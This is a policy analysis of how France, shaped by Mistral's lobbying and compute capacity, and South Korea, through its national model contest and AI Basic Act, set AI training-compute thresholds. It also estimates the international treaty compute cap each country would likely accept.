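The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for the riskiest, and imposed few duties on the companies that made the underlying models. Member states then amended the text in the Council, whose presidency rotates between countries every six months. The Slovenian presidency left out general-purpose AI. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the eventual deal, the French presidency added it in the first half of 2022. The French text extended some duties to general-purpose systems, but only where people used them for high-risk purposes.

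The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 changed the debate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, then the usual term for a large general-purpose model. Parliament's proposed Article 28b would have required developers to test their models with independent experts, reduce foreseeable risks and write extensive documentation before release, however customers later used the model.

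Compute became part of the talks that autumn, when the Spanish presidency circulated a plan before a negotiating session on 24 October, according to an industry statement from Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association. All foundation models would face transparency rules, and "very capable" ones, which the plan defined by computing power, would face more. Parliament dropped its demand for identical rules for everyone. As Tech Policy Press noted at the time, a deal looked close, and the stricter rules would have mainly affected leading companies from outside Europe.

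France opposed the plan anyway, as did Germany and Italy. In November the three governments circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Reuters, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). Companies would have had to follow a code but would not initially have faced penalties for breaking it (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models because of the three governments' opposition (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*).

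### Mistral's part in it

Mistral was seven months old and had 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes unusual access for a company of that size. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner, and Dust's founder wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He had said in office that Europe needed more regulation, but as Mistral's lobbyist he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

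Access doesn't prove influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted stricter rules. But Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, gives the same motive. He reports that the three governments did not want to hold back start-ups such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which might one day challenge American companies.

MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied on the Act. The two companies announced the deal in February 2024. Microsoft invested €15 million, and Mistral was to train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The deal weakens the claim that France was protecting a sovereign company, though it's unclear what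 French officials knew about the talks when they took their position.

### Why 10^25

In December 2023, negotiators were still debating thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured strict rules, examined three of the higher figures in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It counted the private companies' models above each threshold and estimated the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text under discussion.

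| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it, December 2023 | Investment needed per model | Compliance cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 2 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 0 | €2.0 billion | 0.07% |

The ten models came from six companies, five of them American and the other Baidu, from China, so even a threshold of 10^24 would have covered no European company on the day it was agreed. The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €0.8 million for a model at 10^24 and €1 million at 10^25, assuming San Francisco salaries and five extra staff for at least three months. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a minor part of a training budget. Cost alone doesn't explain France's resistance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected more to the prospect of disclosing business secrets.

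An influential July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI had given 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold. In a long session that began on 6 December, negotiators chose a figure ten times lower, agreeing that any model above 10^25 would automatically count as posing systemic risk, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one at that level costs tens of millions of euros. In practice, the threshold fell just below GPT-4, which The Future Society put at about 2.1 × 10^25. The only other model it counted above the threshold was from the American start-up Inflection, and it marked that one as unconfirmed.

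Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold must evaluate those models and protect them against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can argue that a particular model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model on other grounds, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The threshold therefore creates a presumption rather than a firm limit, which makes it easier for a fast follower to accept.

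Below 10^25, the Act exempts developers of open models from most documentation duties and requires only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends above 10^25, so crossing the threshold adds more duties for an open developer than for a closed one. This affects Mistral, which built its reputation on open models.

Finally, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the Act. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. But the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Once the leading developers train at 10^26, a model trained at 10^25 is no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold, a change that would suit France.

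### What France got

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, since binding rules replaced the codes of conduct that France had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the companies had won, because most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed were gone. Both were partly right, since the strict duties survived but applied to one or two American models at the time of the deal. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and within days of the deal Mistral announced $415 million of new investment, according to VentureBeat.

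The French government was less content. After the Belgian presidency presented the final text in January 2024, Paris and Berlin reportedly wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI (Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*). According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the agreement. These efforts failed when Germany decided to support the text and Italy, which held the G7 presidency, chose to avoid a row. All 27 member states approved the text on 2 February.

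France attached conditions to its vote. It wanted the Commission to reassess the threshold and criteria for systemic risk, protect trade secrets and make sure that the Act did not hamper competitive European models. It obtained a "regular update" of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the Act's preamble, but the definition of a systemic-risk model did not change (Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). The French finance ministry said "we have been heard". Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), however, reports that France had considered the threshold too low and backed down.

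France soon had a practical reason to care about the threshold, which had covered no European company in December 2023. On 24 July 2024, a week before the Act came into force, France's leading AI company, Mistral AI, released Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training run used twice as much compute as the threshold.

### Pressure to revise the number

France has kept asking for the threshold to be revised. In its formal statement when the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, published in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it called for updates to the law "in particular for the classification parameters applicable to general-purpose AI models". In January 2025 it went further and asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August 2025, when the duties on model developers would begin, according to a leaked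 document reported by Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The document also called for a legislative pause.

French officials always used the word "update" rather than "raise". But the government had thought 10^25 too low in February 2024, so it is very unlikely to have wanted a lower figure a year later, when its national champion had exceeded that threshold.

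The Commission's July 2025 guidelines kept the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP and added a lower threshold of 10^23, above which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025)). MIRI's draft treaty would ban post-training above the same 10^23 FLOP, whereas EU law requires little more than paperwork above that level.

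In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. France sought allies to separate this urgent delay from the other amendments, to allow time for deeper changes to the Act, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*. Other governments were sceptical. In a policy paper, Mistral AI asks the EU to define the systemic-risk thresholds and to apply new rules only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist, which would in effect postpone many of those rules.

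### How large a model Mistral could train

Mistral publishes the weights of many models, but Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that the company keeps its training logic and data sets private, so outsiders have to estimate its compute. According to the European Open Source AI Index (2026), Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and a licence that allows almost any use. The parameter count alone does not determine the training compute, which also depends on how much data the model processed. At the end of October 2026, the company released the weights of its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) stressed the sovereign control this gives users, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) stressed companies' control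 over their cybersecurity. Both are selling points for customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June.

Mistral's chips limit how large a training run it can do alone. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete a run of about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days by the standard formula. They are probably faster, because the loan comes to about $60,000 per chip, nearly twice the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, which suggests they are Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. Those perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which would raise the largest feasible 90-day run to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

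Mistral has been training models since early 2026 at a 40-megawatt data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to VentureBeat. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so by a rough estimate the site could power 29,000 of them, enough for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Mistral can therefore train well past the EU's threshold on its own hardware, but falls just short of California's 10^26. With Blackwell chips, about one more week of training would exceed that too. A real run would probably be smaller, because Mistral also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, though it can rent more.

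VentureBeat reports that Mistral's €4 billion programme in France and Sweden aims for 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. The table scales up the present site to these targets, assuming that Mistral keeps buying Blackwell chips and could devote all of them to one training run.

| Mistral's capacity | Approximate chips | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips financed in March 2026 | 13,800 | 9 × 10^25 |
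| 200 MW, planned for 2027 | 69,000 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 1 GW, planned for 2030 | 345,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

Newer chips would raise the later figures, and splitting the capacity between countries would make a single training run harder. The 2027 target looks affordable. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a funding round of €3 billion, which Stegmüller, in *Mistral AI*, describes as money for training compute and infrastructure. At the price per chip implied by the March loan, €3 billion would buy about 57,000 chips, which would bring the total, with the existing 13,800, to roughly the number in the table. The 2030 target is much less certain. Even if Mistral meets it, the company would then have only about as much capacity as Anthropic already has at New Carlisle.

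### Public money and the Paris summit

Much of the French government's support for AI consists of attracting investors. On the eve of the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, Macron announced about €109 billion of mainly private investment, much of it foreign and intended for data centres. That figure is a poor guide to the training runs France might attempt, because the data centres' owners may rent the chips to anyone. The state is more closely involved in Mistral's plans. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) presents a group of customers who would commit to buying European computing capacity for several years, and includes endorsements from the heads of ASML and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution.

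The same announcement shows the limits of this independence. Mistral will host GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside its own models, and the chips it is buying are American. The US government could halt the expansion by restricting chip exports, as it halted access to Fable and Mythos.

At EU level, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts public commitments to AI computing at over €20 billion. These include five "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, planned for 2027, and a new French supercomputer, Alice Recoque, due in 2026. In 90 days, a gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly 7 × 10^26 with Blackwell chips. Europe now has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, but if the gigafactories open on schedule and researchers are allowed to use a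 whole one to train a single model, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would constrain a public European project as well as Mistral.

At the Paris summit, Macron called AI "a question of sovereignty and strategic self-determination" and later said there was "no such thing as happy vassalage", according to Chatham House. The summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI was voluntary and set no limit on training, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign it.

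In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, France joined a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. Less than three weeks later, the joint paper opposed binding rules for those models. France came closest to endorsing international rules in its May 2024 statement to the Council, which welcomed the AI Act as "the first building block of AI regulation on a global scale". That statement supports rules in general, but France has not publicly proposed a binding international limit on training compute.

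### A national champion or an objection in principle

If France was protecting Mistral, it should be able to accept a cap that the company won't reach, but if it objected to regulating models at all, it would refuse a cap at any level.

Several facts suggest that France objected on principle. The October 2023 compromise would have spared Mistral its stricter duties, at least at first, and France fought it anyway. Italy signed the joint paper although it had no leading AI start-up to defend. The text France added during its 2022 presidency already tied duties to high-risk uses, and the joint paper moved further from binding rules on models. Since then France has asked for a legislative pause and a deeper reform of the Act.

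Mistral's interests explain more of the record, though. France had reason to expect the company to outgrow an early exemption, as it did with Mistral Large 2, so being exempt at first was not enough. Once codes of conduct were no longer an option, France argued over where to set the threshold, which would have mattered little to a government opposed to any threshold. Bertuzzi found the French government divided. The economy ministry, which was also promoting Mistral, led the resistance, while the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police. France also welcomed new rules for large foreign companies. The January 2025 document that called for a pause also asked the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, its law restraining dominant technology companies, to the whole AI supply chain.

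FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes Macron as having made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation, so a treaty that stopped the company's next model would be a personal defeat for him as well as an industrial one. But Macron has to leave office in 2027, and his successor may be less attached to Mistral or to international rules.

### The threshold France would probably favour

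France would almost certainly refuse a cap at 10^25 FLOP. Its leading AI company, Mistral, passed that level in 2024, and France has objected even to using 10^25 as a trigger for tests and reports. The caps in MIRI's and Miotti's drafts are ten times lower and would end Mistral's large models.

It is less clear whether France would accept a cap somewhat above 10^26. Mistral's chips can support a run of about 9 × 10^25, so with a margin of 2.2 for errors in estimates, the lowest comfortable cap is about 2 × 10^26. A cap of up to 4.5 × 10^26 would still restrain leaders training at 10^27, so France could accept a cap between those two figures today. By 2027, if Mistral reaches 200 megawatts, its largest feasible run would be 4.7 × 10^26, above the top of that range. The leaders would then have to be training at more than 2.3 × 10^27 for a comfortable range to exist. Mistral may never use all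 its chips for one model, and a government content with runs of a few times 10^25 would have much more room. But French officials have resisted limits that their company had not yet reached, and they would probably base their position on Mistral's plans. France would most likely want a cap of at least 5 × 10^26, with a right to raise it, or no cap at all. Confidence is fairly high that France would favour a high cap or none, but low in the specific figure.

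A treaty that required reporting above 10^25 would add little to Mistral's work, because the company already has duties above that threshold under EU law. France would probably accept reporting at 10^25, though it might ask for 10^26 first. If the treaty required licences, France would probably insist on a seat on the body that grants them. In 2024 the French government offered to host part of the new European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, and said it intended to be "very closely involved" wherever the office was located.

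France might not get to choose which treaty threshold it supports, because the EU would probably negotiate at least the parts of a treaty that overlap with the AI Act on behalf of all its members, most of which have no company like Mistral to protect. In February 2024, France held out against the AI Act until Germany changed sides, then voted for it despite considering its threshold of 10^25 FLOP too low.

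## South Korea: a national model contest and a compute threshold in law

South Korea has a compute threshold in force that is ten times higher than the EU's. On published figures, the training runs of its national models are about fifty times too small to reach it. On those facts alone, South Korea would be one of the easier states to satisfy, since a cap far below the leaders' present runs would not affect its models. But the government has concluded that those models are too weak, and in March 2027 it plans to start a much more expensive project that could take the country past its own threshold.

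### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a sovereign Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). That August it chose five consortia, led by the internet company Naver, the mobile operator SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, an offshoot of a games company. *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes the purpose as ending technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign models. The ministry gives the teams graphics processors (GPUs), help with data and the right to call themselves "K-AI" companies, and it planned to eliminate some teams every six months until 2027.

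Naver and NC AI were eliminated from the contest in January 2026. The ministry then held a play-off for a vacant place, and Motif Technologies, a small start-up, won it in February.

The second evaluation, in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinions and 25 for user opinions. Motif had the best international benchmark result. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported. The ministry still eliminated Motif by a narrow margin, and Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung pointed to its lower usability score. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through.

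On the same index, Claude Opus scored 63, Fable 5 scored 62 and GPT-5.6 scored 61. The ministry calculated that a model needed more than 57 to meet the 95% target (Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*). Motif reached about three quarters of the top score and LG about half, so a year into the contest no team was near the target.

The ministry increased each surviving team's allocation from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000, at a rental cost of roughly 40 billion won per team. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said that the earlier level of support was too small for a world-class frontier model (Edaily). At the August briefing, Ryu spoke of a consensus on abandoning the present approach, and the ministry raised the possibility of putting its resources into one large model.

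### A second, larger project

For several weeks it was unclear whether the contest would continue. Bae then promised that it would, and in early October the ministry announced that it would run alongside a separate frontier programme. The contest should produce two finalists in February 2027, and the frontier programme is due to start the following month with 4.7 trillion won of public money (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

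In an interview published as *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (Ahn, 2026), Ryu said that the state would invest in the new programme as a shareholder and that he wants private investors to put in a similar amount. He said that teams with 1,000 GPUs each could not keep up with frontier models and that investment had to move to "a completely different" scale. The ministry had not yet decided which company would lead, what legal form the venture would take or whether foreigners could invest.

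Ryu also called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, and set a goal of coming close to China's best models. Park (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, reports a more ambitious goal of surpassing the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Both goals measure Korea against Chinese models, so in a treaty it would want a threshold at least as high as the leading Chinese companies' training runs.

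Bae's stated reason is that he expects the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to grow much wider, though he concedes that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (Seo (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). Ha Jung-woo, the senior official on the president's AI strategy council, cites June's American export controls on Mythos 5. He warned in August that such controls could return at any time and said that Korea "needs to maintain its own capabilities to make frontier AI models" (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

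### How large the Korean runs are

The calculations so far have worked from chips. SK Telecom has published enough about its contest model, A.X K2, to work from the model itself, using a common rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Only active parameters count towards this total. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network.

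SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the training data at about 8.5 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

SK Telecom used 512 B200s for about 70 days, which provides a check on the rule-of-thumb estimate. At 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each and the standard 35% utilisation, the chips would deliver about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 22%, which isn't surprising for a model of this type. The rule of thumb also leaves out some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own practice attempts. The true figure is probably between the two estimates.

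The same method works for two other Korean models. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 10 trillion tokens for the predecessor of A.X K2, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives about 12.5 trillion for the model that Motif entered in August.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
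| Motif 3 (Motif) | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |

Upstage's entry, Solar Open 2, has 15 billion active parameters (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026)), so its training compute would pass 10^24 FLOP only if Upstage trained it on more than about 11 trillion tokens.

The 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI and Miotti drafts would therefore have forbidden both SK Telecom models, and Motif 3 would have been a borderline case. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about six times the compute used to train A.X K2, and Korea's own threshold of 10^26 is about sixty times that compute.

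The table also gives some support to critics who think compute is a poor proxy for ability. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with about 15% less compute than A.X K1, yet the newer model did better across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. Motif used about 40% less than SK Telecom and scored twelve points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. That is only one index, and the ministry had doubts about how much it measured. But within this narrow range, the amount of compute evidently does not explain why some Korean teams did better than others.

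### What limits them

More chips would still lead to larger training runs almost immediately. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens available but trained on roughly half of them because it lacked the compute and time to use the rest. Money Today (2026) reported that the company plans to build models with a trillion parameters or more, but the total parameter count matters less for training compute than it might seem. A.X K2 has a third more parameters than A.X K1 but took less compute to train because the active portion did not grow.

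With its new allocation of 1,000 B200s, a team could complete a training run of about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and would need about four and a half months to reach the EU's threshold. Pooling all three teams' chips for one model would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, roughly the compute used to train Mistral Large 2 in 2024. The consolidation that the ministry discussed in August would therefore have been enough on its own for Korea to match the scale France had reached two years earlier.

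The frontier programme is much larger. The ministry has not announced how many chips it will buy, but the contest's rental price allows an estimate. If 40 billion won rents 1,000 B200s for one six-month round, the programme's 4.7 trillion won would rent about 117,000 for six months, or just under 20,000 for three years. In 90 days, 20,000 B200s could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If half the money went on staff, data and other costs, the run would shrink to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If private investors matched the state's funding and all the money went on chips, it would be about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

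| Korean project | Chips for one run | Largest feasible run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One contest team, since August 2026 | 1,000 B200s | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| All three teams combined | 3,000 B200s | 2 × 10^25 |
| Frontier programme, half its public money on chips | 10,000 B200s | 7 × 10^25 |
| Frontier programme, all its public money on chips | 20,000 B200s | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| The same, with matching private money | 40,000 B200s | 2.7 × 10^26 |

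The last three rows are rough estimates, because buying chips may be cheaper than renting them, newer chips will be faster, and the government may spend the money over more or fewer than three years. But the estimates range from a little below Korea's legal threshold to well above it.

### The threshold in the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on developers of high-performance AI, and the decree sets the compute criterion at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. That number was still in force in August 2026, when BSA (2026), a software lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on new rules for applying it.

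A model must meet three conditions: it must exceed the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Exceeding the threshold is therefore not enough in Korea, whereas the EU treats a model above its threshold as risky unless the developer can show otherwise.

A developer whose model meets the three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system for handling safety incidents. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the ministry's non-binding guidelines, under which a group independent of the development team should assess risks every quarter and documents should reach the ministry within three months. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU to have a model evaluated, and Korea's risk assessments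 are about the closest any other state comes to one.

A developer must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours, describe its first response within seven days and report the outcome within 15. BSA complains that California generally allows 15 days for the first report and reserves the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $22,500, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

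No Korean model comes close to meeting the compute condition. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model anywhere met the full test, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Epoch AI estimates that at least two of xAI's models are well above 10^26, so the government must either have doubted such estimates or thought that those models failed one of the other two conditions.

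How Korea counts compute matters almost as much as where it sets the threshold. A draft notice quoted by BSA counts all training-related computation, including data processing and fine-tuning, except work that did not materially improve the model. Upstage built Solar Open 2 partly from the weights of Solar Open 1, and it's unclear whether the compute used for the older model would count towards the newer one. BSA also points out that if a company heavily modifies someone else's model and its additional training takes the total past 10^26, that company takes on every duty under Article 32, including for training decisions it never saw, and the original developer has none. The same question would arise with every open-weight model under a treaty that counted cumulative compute.

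### Why the ministry chose 10^26

In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited regulatory trends abroad and advances in the technology as reasons for its compute threshold. An attachment compared the EU's 10^25 with California's 10^26, and the ministry chose California's. The ministry also described its general approach as promoting the industry more than regulating it, with only "the minimum necessary requirements".

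Industry groups did not think this was minimal enough, although they mostly complained about other things. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, objected to the transparency rules, the procedure for deciding which uses count as high-impact, and the impact assessments. The Washington think tank ITIF did criticise the threshold. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists compute thresholds among the Act's "blunt obligations" and favours oversight based on how systems perform. BSA asked the ministry to postpone its detailed rules until the study group on reforming the Act, which started in March 2026, had finished its work. BSA expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

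Critics on the other side thought the decree had left the law with little force. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported complaints that the decree covered too little and neglected human rights, in a debate where one side called the result "effectively unregulated". The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min made the most detailed case in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, arguing that the ministry neutralised the Act by delaying its penalties and narrowing its reach, and that a compute threshold ten times the European one ensures that very few models will ever qualify.

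### Protecting Korean firms, or following Washington

Min's reading suggests that the threshold protects Korean companies, but the ministry didn't need to set it at 10^26 FLOP to protect the contest. A threshold of 10^25 would also have exempted every contest model, since the largest took an estimated 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Even a team that used its whole chip allocation for 90 days could not have reached 10^25.

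The government must therefore have had another reason for choosing 10^26 over 10^25. On present estimates, the models exempted by the higher threshold are mostly American and Chinese, plus Mistral's. American companies sell heavily in Korea, their trade associations lobbied on the decree, and a stricter threshold than California's would have given them another complaint to take to Washington. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said that Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", which fits a government that wanted to avoid standing out.

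The ministry may instead have been leaving room for growth. It said it had considered the growth of the domestic industry, and a large share of the feasible runs under the frontier programme falls between 10^25 and 10^26. But the ministry chose the threshold a year before it announced that programme. Foresight may have played a part, but copying the American number is enough to explain the choice.

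Korea would almost certainly accept a treaty duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP or to document their risks, because its own law already imposes such a duty. The law gives no indication that the government would accept a cap at the same level.

The law could also change. In August 2026 ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won, of the conservative People Power Party, proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety (Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). His office argued that the Act has no proper system for dealing with high-risk models. The new power could cover a dangerous model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. In November the president's AI strategy council decided that the government would amend existing laws, including the Act, before writing new ones (Kim (2026), in *AI 입법,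 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, will get separate legislation. SK Telecom has already supplied A.X K1 for defence use, so Korea may well ask for a military exemption in a treaty. The United States and China would want one too, and a compute cap that exempted military models would restrain very little.

### The Seoul summit and since

Korea has supported thresholds more in its diplomacy than in its law. In May 2024 it co-hosted the second AI safety summit with Britain, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Two of the signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were Korean. Naver has since left the national contest, and none of the three remaining teams is led by an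 original signatory.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a parallel promise to work on identifying the thresholds at which frontier models would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, and to bring proposals to the next summit, in Paris. All seven fast followers signed, but China did not. The thresholds concerned what models could do, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the ministers gave no figure in FLOP. The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds, and the promise lapsed without any government having to say which thresholds it would accept.

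The Seoul commitments are still relevant to Korea's preferences. Companies promised to stop developing a model if it becomes too dangerous, however little compute it used, so Korea has in principle endorsed a reason for halting development. But each company sets its own danger threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. A treaty would take both decisions away from companies, and the Seoul texts don't show whether Korea would accept that.

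Korea opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024, which would help to choose the threshold under the kind of treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. President Lee Jae-myung chaired a debate on AI at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025. His government's main ambition, though, is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The national AI strategy council's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the official plan for 2026 to 2028, lists twelve strategic areas. The first is an "AI highway" of computing infrastructure, the fourth is securing Korean models and the last is a "global AI initiative".

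By August 2026 officials meant something different by security than they had at Seoul. Ryu said leading countries increasingly treated AI models as national security assets (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026), and Bae wants frontier AI to become a national strategic asset for Korea. A cap on the leaders would also narrow the gap that worries Bae, but he, Ha and Ryu all concluded that Korea should build more.

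### The threshold Korea would probably favour

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would end the national contest, so Korea would almost certainly refuse it. Whether Korea would accept a higher cap below the frontier depends on which of its two programmes the government is trying to protect.

If the contest were the only consideration, Korea could accept a lower cap than France. The largest run that one team could complete in 90 days is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so with the usual margin of 2.2 for errors in estimates, Korea could accept a cap of about 1.5 × 10^25. That would restrain the leaders even if their runs were as small as 10^26. France could not accept such a cap, because Mistral's chips already allow larger runs.

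The frontier programme removes most of this advantage. If its largest feasible run is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the lowest comfortable cap rises to about 2.9 × 10^26, and a cap of up to 4.5 × 10^26 would still restrain leaders who train at 10^27. With matching private money, the lowest comfortable cap would be about 5.9 × 10^26, which is too high to restrain those leaders. Korea could still train a smaller model than its chips allow. Chinese developers have built strong models with modest runs, and a programme that aims only to match them may not need 10^26 FLOP.

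The timing of a treaty could therefore change Korea's position. Before March 2027 the government has a budget but no contractor, and switching to a smaller training run would disappoint few people. Once a lead company, its private investors and a state bank have committed money to one large model, Korea would have a national champion, much as France has Mistral, and officials would find it very hard to accept a cap below the size of that model's next training run.

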